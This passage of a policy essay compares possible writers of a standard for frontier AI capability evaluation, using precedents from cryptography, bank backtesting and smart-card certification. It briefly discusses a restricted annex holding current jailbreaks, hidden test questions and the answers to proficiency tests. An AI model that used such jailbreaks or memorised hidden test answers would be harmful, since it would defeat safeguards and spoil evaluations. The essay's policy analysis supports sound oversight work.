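Publication also helped outsiders much more with DES than it would in frontier evaluation today. The designers of DES published everything needed to run the cipher and hid only their reasons. AI evaluators more often keep the setup itself private, which leaves outsiders little to test. Outsiders do find faults when they can run the exact setup, as OpenAI's researchers did with the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Ciphers also stay the same for decades. Outsiders needed more than fifteen years to confirm the strength of the S-boxes, and a scaffold would be many generations out of date by then.

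Someone reported the attack a year before NIST published its standard, and the algorithm stayed in it for years after the public warning. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reports that reviewers blamed a lack of in-house expertise and too much trust in the NSA. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommended that NIST hire more experts. The reviewers wrote that NIST may take the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when necessary.

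A committee on frontier evaluation would need the same ability when a developer assures it that a method is sound. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer on the review panel, thought the direct harm might be small because few people might have used the generator. But he considered the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable", according to Threatpost.

### Simon and Speck, the ciphers that ISO experts refused

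In 2013 the NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, designed for very small devices with little computing power. In 2014 it proposed them for an ISO standard on lightweight cryptography. The committee could see both algorithms in full and read a good deal of independent analysis, but it couldn't see the NSA's own analysis, and for more than two years the agency gave no detailed account of its design choices. Delegates had also learned from Dual_EC_DRBG and brought it up in the meetings.

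The main dispute was over the number of rounds. A cipher repeats the same scrambling step in rounds, and its security margin is the share of those rounds that the best known attack can't reach. A small margin leaves little protection if someone improves the attack. In 2017 the NSA's designers released a paper in which they said every version kept a margin above 25%. Experts on the committee combined figures from the same paper and calculated margins of 12.5% to 27.8% for all but the smallest version of Simon, and at most 18.2% for Speck. The designers revised the estimate the experts had used, replying that it was deliberately cautious and that the experts had misread it.

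The experts had done this without access to the NSA's secret work, by testing the agency's claims against its own numbers. They couldn't get any further. Delegates asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. The NSA's representatives refused to answer.

Under the committee's rules, a two-thirds majority could count as consensus if there was doubt. The countries voted three times:

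| Ballot | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In the early 2017 vote another 26 countries abstained, and many national bodies don't have the expertise to judge such a proposal. The mid-2017 vote passed the threshold, but the opponents' objections were still unanswered, so the committee held another ballot. In April 2018 the countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with 4 abstentions. The committee's experts said that, on the information they had, there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, but that they were not judging the ciphers' quality.

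A different committee under the same organisations reached the opposite result. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification, the technology in many electronic tags. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. That committee could not inspect the secret knowledge either, so the outcome also depended on who sat on it and how much unexplained design they were willing to accept.

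Nobody appears to have publicly broken the full version of Simon or Speck, so the lightweight-cryptography committee may have turned down good designs. Rejecting them did little harm because device makers had other ciphers with published reasoning behind them. A committee that rejected a developer's unexplained elicitation method would have no comparable alternative to recommend. The history of Simon and Speck supports the third premise as a rule of caution. Committees can codify what they can't check, but they can't tell at the time whether the standard will turn out like DES or like Dual_EC_DRBG.

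### Judging banks' models by their losses

Large banks use private mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading, and supervisors use the estimates to decide how much capital each bank must hold. A bank that underestimates its risk can hold less capital, so it has a motive to use a model that gives low estimates. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out a way to check the estimates without judging the model's inner workings. Every day the bank states a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, and the supervisor counts how often its actual losses exceed that figure.

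Such a day is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Committee sorted the results into three zones. With 0 to 4 exceptions, a bank is in the green zone, and nothing happens. With 5 to 9, it is in the yellow zone, and its capital requirement usually rises. The formula multiplies the bank's estimated loss by at least 3, and the supervisor adds between 0.40 and 0.85 to that multiplier, depending on the number of exceptions. Ten or more exceptions put the bank in the red zone, which adds 1.00 to the multiplier and triggers an investigation.

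The Committee chose these limits by calculating how often chance would mislead the supervisor. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the probability of no exceptions at all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. Adding the probabilities of one, two, three and four exceptions gives 89.2%. An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck alone. The same calculation for worse models, from the Committee's figures, gives these results:

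| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that covers losses on only 98% of days, rather than the required 99%, is wrong twice as often as it should be, but it still has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its estimate by about 14% to meet the standard. The Committee acknowledged that no limit could catch the bad models without also punishing many good ones, but it preferred an imperfect test to one based purely on judgement.

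The Basel rule also put the burden of proof on the bank. In the yellow zone, the supervisor should raise the capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. A harmonised European standard puts the burden on the authority instead. A standard for AI evaluators could adapt the Basel rule by requiring a larger safety margin from any developer whose past estimates had turned out too low.

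The test is still in use, and the current version of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* includes backtesting for individual trading desks. But it didn't prevent the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when several large banks had far more than ten exceptions in a year. The exceptions showed that the models were wrong only after the banks had lost the money. The basic count also treats a loss just above the estimate the same as one ten times as large, although the Committee told supervisors to take the size into account.

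The Basel approach offers AI regulators a good general idea, because a supervisor can check a private method by its results without understanding it. But the comparison fails on the most important point, because banks produce a result every trading day and can afford most of the losses that exceed their forecasts. Severe AI harms don't produce daily results to count, and a regulator can't wait for several of them before finding out which evaluator was careless.

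The regulator would learn little even from a long period without a catastrophe. Suppose a developer claims that each of its models has at most a 1% chance of causing one, when the true figure is 10%. The developer would still have about a 12% chance of releasing 20 models without a catastrophe. With one observation a year, the regulator would need 250 years to run the Basel test.

A regulator could instead count a more common event, such as outside teams beating a developer's stated limits on its model's performance. For each of 250 cyber tasks, the developer would state a success rate that it was 99% confident nobody would beat with the same model within a year. Outside teams would try to beat these limits after release. As with the banks, an honest and competent developer should see about 2.5 of its limits beaten. The count would measure the part of the elicitation gap that others had managed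 to close.

The independence assumption might not hold, because a single better scaffold could break dozens of limits at once. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision faced a similar problem. It recognised that a sudden change in the markets could cause many exceptions for the same reason, and let supervisors respond differently in extraordinary cases. Outside teams would also need a version of the model without its safeguards, or the count would partly measure how well the safeguards worked. Nobody could safely run the exercise in public for biological weapons. Proficiency tests with planted abilities avoid some of these difficulties because they produce results to count before release.

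### Smart cards and a closed group of attackers

Bank cards, passports and identity cards contain chips that store secret keys. An attacker with a card and a laboratory can measure the chip's power use while it computes, or fire a laser at it to cause errors, and may be able to work out the key. Governments and card issuers want assurance that this is difficult. A standard that listed every known attack would help thieves and would soon be out of date.

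The industry's solution is to publish the evaluation criteria and keep new attack methods confidential. The Common Criteria, an international standard, set out what a manufacturer must document and what an evaluation has to cover. A licensed laboratory then tries to break the chip, and a government certification body reviews its work. In Europe, laboratories, certification bodies, chip makers and others in the industry share new attack methods through a specialist group called JHAS and agree on how seriously to take them.

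The group publishes its system for rating attacks. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the chip it requires, among other factors. A certifier promises only that the evaluators found no practical attack below a certain level of difficulty, not that nobody can break the chip. The committee that maintains the Common Criteria can therefore write a useful standard without knowing the latest laser technique. It can see the criteria and the rating system, and relies on people who know the attacks to apply them.

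Of the five cases, this one comes closest to frontier evaluation, where elicitation methods also go out of date and can be dangerous to publish. A rating system would clarify the duty to match the abilities of misuse actors, since evaluators could report that, for example, three experts working for two months found no way to get dangerous help from a model. It would also make low scores easier to interpret, because the claim would be limited to a stated amount of effort.

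The differences are mostly about incentives. A chip maker that learns of a new attack from a rival can protect its own products, and it gives away little by sharing one it has found. An AI developer that explains how to get the best out of its model may be revealing part of its product to competitors. Chip makers also submit their products because banks and governments won't buy many of them without a certificate. Few buyers of AI models ask for proof of a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a similar group would need another source of pressure to get the newest models in time. JHAS also deals with kinds of attack that specialists have studied for decades, whereas elicitation changes with each generation of models.

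A closed group can also miss flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues reported a serious flaw in how certain chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys. The chips had passed certification, and Estonia had put them in its national identity cards. The researchers didn't have the manufacturer's code or belong to the evaluation team. They found the flaw by noticing an unusual pattern in the chips' public keys, which anyone could collect. Outsiders can examine a released AI model in much the same way, but by then its developer and the original evaluators have already decided that it was safe to release.

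## Who could write the standard, and what each writer could see

The smart-card industry can keep its attack methods private because it has agreed who writes the public criteria and who holds the secrets. Frontier AI evaluation has no such agreement yet. The European committee, the Commission's AI Office, government institutes and the developers themselves could each write a standard. They differ in how much of the evaluators' know-how they can see, whether they can check what others tell them, whose interests they represent and how quickly they can revise it.

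### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21 has the strongest formal claim, since the EU normally gets its harmonised standards from bodies like CEN and CENELEC. Its members are national standards bodies, which each agree on a position with interested people at home and send delegates. Individual experts write the drafts in working groups. Four EU-funded European organisations represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Some have real influence. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group that handles the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But their funding is small. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, gets about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

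Outsiders can't easily find out how many of the experts work for industry. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no official figures. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. A questionnaire that the inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 suggests that more than half come from civil society organisations, public authorities and academia or are independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies dominate the work. Both could be true, because a large company can pay someone to draft for weeks, while an academic may only have time to join a call. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants with industrial clients, and the campaign group wanted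 consultants to disclose their clients.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs. The difficulty would be greater for frontier evaluation, because nearly everyone with recent experience of the newest models works for a developer or needs a developer's permission to test. A strict rule would leave the committee with few people who know the subject, but a lax one would let companies help write the tests they have to pass.

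### What the committee can see and check

JTC 21 drafts its standards in confidence. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies, and participants may not reveal who said what in a meeting without the speaker's consent. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to widen participation, refers readers to their national standards body for details of any draft.

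JTC 21's process is too closed for campaigners but still too open for developers, whose rivals may have experts in the same working group. A company that explained its scaffold there would also assign the exploitation rights in its contribution to CEN and CENELEC, although it could normally keep using the material. JTC 21 can therefore expect to see published methods and any general advice that companies don't mind their competitors hearing.

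The committee can't make up for this by checking, since it has no laboratory and no right to test a model. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also judged an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, partly because the two have different concepts of risk.

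These reviews show that the officials can tell whether a text serves the law, but this kind of review couldn't establish whether an elicitation clause would catch a dangerous model, because that depends on how the clause works on real models.

The Commission's checklist for these reviews could cause trouble for an evaluation standard. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A clause that calls for a qualified team, a minimum amount of skilled labour or a large token budget is about competence and resources. If the drafters had to drop such clauses, they would have to rely more on fixed methods or performance targets.

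The Commission may apply that last criterion loosely where the law regulates a company's conduct. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from an Irish law firm, the Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, although that standard covers a provider's internal procedures. It is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, and it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. Article 55 also places the duty to evaluate on the provider, so the Commission might treat an evaluation standard the same way.

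### Five years to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021 and adopted EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, in July 2026. Most of its requirements are of the kind that is easiest to write without inside knowledge, because a quality management system is a set of documented procedures.

By October 2025 the delays were so serious that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group from its already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would get these drafts for information and final comments before a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the members could skip the formal vote that usually follows. CEN-CENELEC explained that any comments from the enquiry would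 then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

Skipping the vote saves time but weakens the safeguards that justify the slow procedure. An expert might point out a flaw during the enquiry and still see it published. If the Commission cited that text, companies could rely on it until the next version appeared. The small drafting group is easier to defend, at least for frontier evaluation. Five people who had recently tested new models would probably write a better clause on scaffolds than a hundred who had only read about them. But the public would need to know who the five were and whom they worked for to judge whether to trust the result.

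The Commission proposed an overhaul of the European standards system on 6 October 2026, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The proposal aims to cut the average development time to four years, but other parts could matter more here. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity, and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system under certain conditions. Other standards organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised.

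Frontier evaluation is urgent and highly specialised, so the last change might allow European law to use standards written by government institutes or an industry body. That would bring the drafting closer to the people who do the evaluations, but further from the consumer groups and trade unions that the present system funds, unless the new bodies had to include them. The proposal would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to include such groups. Whether similar duties would bind outside organisations depends on the final wording, which the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on.

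### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman's inquiry concerned two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ordered access to finished standards. The campaigners argued that the same principles should apply to the drafting stage, giving access to minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations.

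The Commission disagreed, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so nobody can claim an overriding public interest in the drafts or minutes before then. It also said that it would have to refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the department responsible for AI didn't receive the minutes directly. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on these preparatory documents. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

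On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. Her requests aren't binding, but they put the responsibility on the Commission, which had called the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC a matter for those organisations.

Greater openness of this kind would help with only part of the problem. If JTC 21 ever drafted a standard on frontier evaluation, a list of participants and their employers would show whether any participant had done such evaluations, and minutes might show whose objection had removed a demanding clause. Neither would reveal how to elicit a model's abilities, because developers wouldn't have told the committee. For the same reason, publishing the minutes would reveal little dangerous information.

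### The AI Office

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documentation and any further information needed to show that they comply, whereas JTC 21 can only ask for it. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the information isn't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

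The first requests, in August 2026, fell into two groups. One required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules and summarise their training data. The other covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the companies that received it, but according to Mondaq, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it had gone to developers of some of the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

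Over time the Office could build up knowledge of how elicitation differs across companies, which neither a developer nor an independent evaluator has. Companies that sign the Code of Practice have to report how they elicited their models and enclose random samples from the tests. An official who had read ten companies' reports could see that, say, eight kept the model's reasoning between steps and two discarded it.

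The Office would find it awkward to use this knowledge in a standard. If one company had discovered a better technique and kept it secret, a clause requiring it would reveal it to everyone else. The Office could ask the other companies more general questions, such as whether they had tested several ways of managing long records, but a sharp engineer might learn a lot from such a question. Techniques that several companies had found independently would be much easier to write down, since those companies would learn little from the clause.

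Reading reports also takes less skill than running tests. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the Office has in-house technical expertise on AI and can call on the Joint Research Centre. It based its confidence partly on the review of JTC 21's drafts, which is weak evidence that the Office's staff could find a dangerous ability that a developer had missed. But the Office has begun to monitor frontier AI, as the Code's chairs wanted. According to Uuk, it gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research on 16 November 2026. A Scientific Panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also advises the Office.

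The Office can't write a harmonised standard itself. The Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity, but only after it has asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard and they have refused or failed to deliver an adequate one in time. The Commission hasn't asked for one on general-purpose models, so it can't use this route yet. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning common specifications for high-risk systems either, although it might issue guidance to fill gaps.

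Other routes are faster. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice under the Office's supervision in about nine months. In 2024 Patricia Paskov, Lukas Berglund, Everett Smith and Lisa Soder proposed a permanent version of this arrangement, an EU taskforce on evaluation standards for general-purpose AI within the bodies the Act created. They wanted results to follow from the test and not from a flaw in its design (internal validity), and to hold for the real situations the test is meant to predict (external validity). They also wanted other evaluators to be able to reproduce the results and use the tests in new settings.

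A taskforce could revise its standards as models changed, but the four researchers recognised that it would need commitments from developers to succeed. Its members would also need somewhere to practise, which a body suggested by the Hungarian government might provide. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the country's science and technology minister promoted a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts at a meeting in Brussels on 1 December. The experts would take part while companies were developing and testing their models, assess the risks, and slow or stop development if necessary.

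Hungary presented the team as a means of control, not as an author of standards. Still, after a few years of such work, the EU would have people who knew from experience what a method clause should contain. The minister argued that companies' voluntary promises weren't enough. Hungary described its October paper as an informal contribution to the debate. Existing law gives the Commission no such power over development, so the team would need new legislation or the companies' agreement. Most of the developers are American, and they might not agree.

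### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI are the only candidates that can both see several developers' evaluation work and do such work themselves. If a draft clause recommended a token budget, AISI's staff could test it on a current model within days and find out whether the budget hid any of the model's capabilities. They also write quickly. The international network's guidance appeared in July 2026, and AISI can revise its own protocols at any time.

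AISI set out a plan in October 2026 to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. This order is sensible because it gives evaluators time to learn which practices still work on a new generation of models before a committee standardizes them. In the United States, NIST has been trying something similar since 2025 with its "zero drafts". Its staff collect comments, write a first text and submit it to a private standards committee. The committee gets a better starting point than it could produce alone, and people outside the government still decide the final text.

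Some institute staff could help European drafters directly. Britain's standards body, BSI, remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after the country left the EU, so British evaluators can join JTC 21 in the ordinary way. They couldn't share much of what they know, since AISI learns it from developers in confidence or from the intelligence agencies. But a former tester could still recognise, without revealing a scaffold, that a proposed clause wouldn't have caught the failures she has seen.

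However, the institutes represent governments that have their own interests in the AI industry. When the US Department of Commerce renamed the American centre CAISI in June 2025, it listed among the centre's tasks guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance in international AI standards. An American draft on evaluation might be technically excellent and still omit a duty that European legislators wanted. European committee members could notice a missing duty by reading the text, but would find it much harder to notice that a test was too weak.

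### The developers' own standards body

The developers know most about their newest models, and in 2026 three of them began to organise a standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money to attract first-rate staff and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

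The plan had changed by the end of that month. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had originally wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order from the White House didn't win enough support within the administration. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not announced a choice.

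These reports describe an organisation in preparation, though some coverage treats it as if it already existed. No launch had been confirmed when the reports appeared, and the companies' timetable allowed for one as late as 2027. According to Stan, the body would write rules on pre-release tests and incident reports and approve external auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce the rules.

The companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. An authority without government oversight would have FINRA's industry funding but not the supervision that makes people willing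 to rely on FINRA. And if membership were voluntary, a company that disliked a demanding test could leave.

The authority's technical staff might still be able to learn how several developers elicit their models' capabilities, which is hard for every other candidate. This would require the companies to trust one another enough to tell them. The staff could also check a proposed method on unreleased models. Rival developers have some reason to cooperate, because an incident at one company brings regulatory scrutiny to all of them. But they would also want standards that don't delay releases. The standard would probably have good technical clauses on how to run a test and more lenient ones on how much testing is enough.

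Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he isn't neutral, but his worry is reasonable, because a testing standard that only a handful of companies can afford to meet would protect them from smaller rivals. A committee could reduce this risk by applying the expensive clauses only to models above a certain level of ability. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam.

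Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, five days after the report in The Information. Under the accord, each company building frontier models should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

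The accord is voluntary, and no agency supervises it. The National Law Review points out that it doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what methods auditors should use or what they should publish. The accord therefore creates demand for an evaluation standard, which would have to settle these matters, and the planned authority would be the natural body to write it. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so a text that developers wrote for themselves could one day become a legal standard.

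Some American state legislators have sought a middle course in which the state approves private verifiers. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate independent organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. This resembles the European presumption of conformity, but relies on a private verifier's judgement instead of a published standard. The state could not judge the verifiers' elicitation skill itself, so it would need something like a proficiency test to choose them. Competing verifiers might also attract customers by being lenient.

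### A public standard with a restricted annex

The committee has broad representation but sees little. The institutes and developers see much more, but they answer to their own governments or shareholders. One way to combine their strengths is a public standard with a restricted annex. The committee would write the public part and authorize a small group of vetted experts to maintain the annex, which only people who needed it could read.

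The public part could contain most of what an evaluation standard requires. It would state the duties, the minimum skilled labour and time, the rules for separating development tasks from test tasks, the records testers must keep, and when two teams' scores are comparable. It would also require testers to use every relevant technique in the current annex or explain why they didn't.

The restricted annex should be short. Knowledge that evaluators just haven't written up, such as a warning that some harnesses throw away a model's reasoning, belongs in the public text. The annex would cover material that needs to stay secret, which might include current jailbreaks, details of how a particular group could misuse a model, hidden test questions, and the answers to proficiency tests with planted abilities. Each entry could have a date, a summary of the evidence and a review deadline, so that a technique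 would be dropped if it no longer worked on current models.

The main argument for splitting the standard into public duties and a restricted annex is that the two parts can change at different speeds. A rule about separating development and test tasks could stay the same for ten years, while the annex's keepers might replace half of it after a single new model. Unvetted committee members could still judge whether the public duties were strict enough, and an attacker would learn nothing useful from the public text. The smart-card industry's closed group shows that such a division can last.

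EU law can include restricted rules, as it does in aviation security. The EU publishes the general rules for airports and passengers, but it puts sensitive details, such as exactly how staff should screen certain items, in a separate Commission decision that only authorities and companies with a need to know may read.

The arrangement came after a 2005 incident in which security staff at Vienna airport removed a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, from a plane because he had tennis racquets in his hand luggage. The EU had never published the annex that listed forbidden articles, and in 2009 the Court of Justice held that an unpublished annex couldn't impose obligations on individuals. An authority therefore couldn't fine a developer for breaking a rule that existed only in a restricted annex, at least if the annex had the force of EU law and the developer couldn't read it.

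Under the Court's reasoning in *Public.Resource.Org*, the public also has a strong claim to read all of a harmonised standard, including the annex, once the Commission cites it. Whether that claim succeeds might depend on what the annex contains. The case concerned the exception for commercial interests in the EU's law on access to documents, which an overriding public interest can defeat. The same law's exception for public security has no such override. Withholding an annex of jailbreaks and weapons scenarios would therefore be easier to defend legally than withholding an annex of companies' preferred scaffolds. No court has decided this point for a harmonised standard.

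The drafters could lower the legal risk by putting every obligation in the public part and addressing the annex to the testers. The Commission might also cite only the public part. A company would then gain the presumption of conformity by meeting the published duties, including hiring an evaluator the keepers had approved. The few companies with duties under Article 55 could confidentially receive the sections that affected them. They would mostly welcome a list of working jailbreaks, since they could block them. But the blocked entries would be useless for the next test, so the keepers would have to go on looking for new ones.

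The design would also weaken the standard's legitimacy, because national delegates would have to approve it without being able to read a part that could decide whether a model passes. Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard in much the same way, when drafters accepted constants whose origin the NSA wouldn't explain. Requiring the keepers to publish old entries once the danger had passed would help, because outsiders could then judge whether the secrecy had been justified. Each delegation could also send someone with a security clearance to inspect the annex. Consumer groups and trade unions, the weakest members, would probably learn the least this way, since they seldom employ people with both a clearance and experience of testing models.

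Dependence on foreign institutes may be Europe's most serious obstacle. The people best able to fill the annex work for AISI, CAISI, a few non-profits and the developers, most of which are in Britain or the United States. In September 2026 the US government reportedly tried to delay even Britain's access to new models. If the US or British government stopped contributing, the annex's keepers might not notice for months that it had fallen behind, because an old list of techniques looks as complete as a current one.

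The EU could build its own supply of evaluators, and Britain's experience suggests this would depend more on money and a few well-connected recruits than on time. An annual budget like AISI's would be small for a body serving 27 countries. Getting regular access to new models would be harder, and the writers of an annex need steady experience with them. A voluntary annex attached to the Code of Practice could begin sooner, since companies already send the Office unpublished details of their tests. Mistakes in it would also do less harm than mistakes in a harmonised standard.

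The table compares the possible writers, including the keepers of a restricted annex.

| Writer | What it can see | What it can check | Interests it represents | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Published methods and whatever members volunteer | The wording of drafts, but not results on models | National standards bodies, industry, and funded groups for consumers, unions and small firms | Five years from its creation to its first cited standard |
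| AI Office | Documents it demands and the reports companies send under the Code | Models, under Article 92, but with limited testing experience | The EU public, and the Commission's own policy aims | About nine months for the Code |
| AISI and CAISSI | Several developers' models, when companies and governments allow it | Almost any method, by running it | Their national governments | Months or less |
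| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Potentially the founding companies' private methods | Methods on unreleased models, if members agree | The developers that fund it | Unknown until it starts work |
| Committee with a restricted annex | The committee sees the public part, and vetted experts see both | Vetted experts can run tests if they have access to models | The committee's members, with influence from the keepers' home institutions | Years for the public part, months for the annex |
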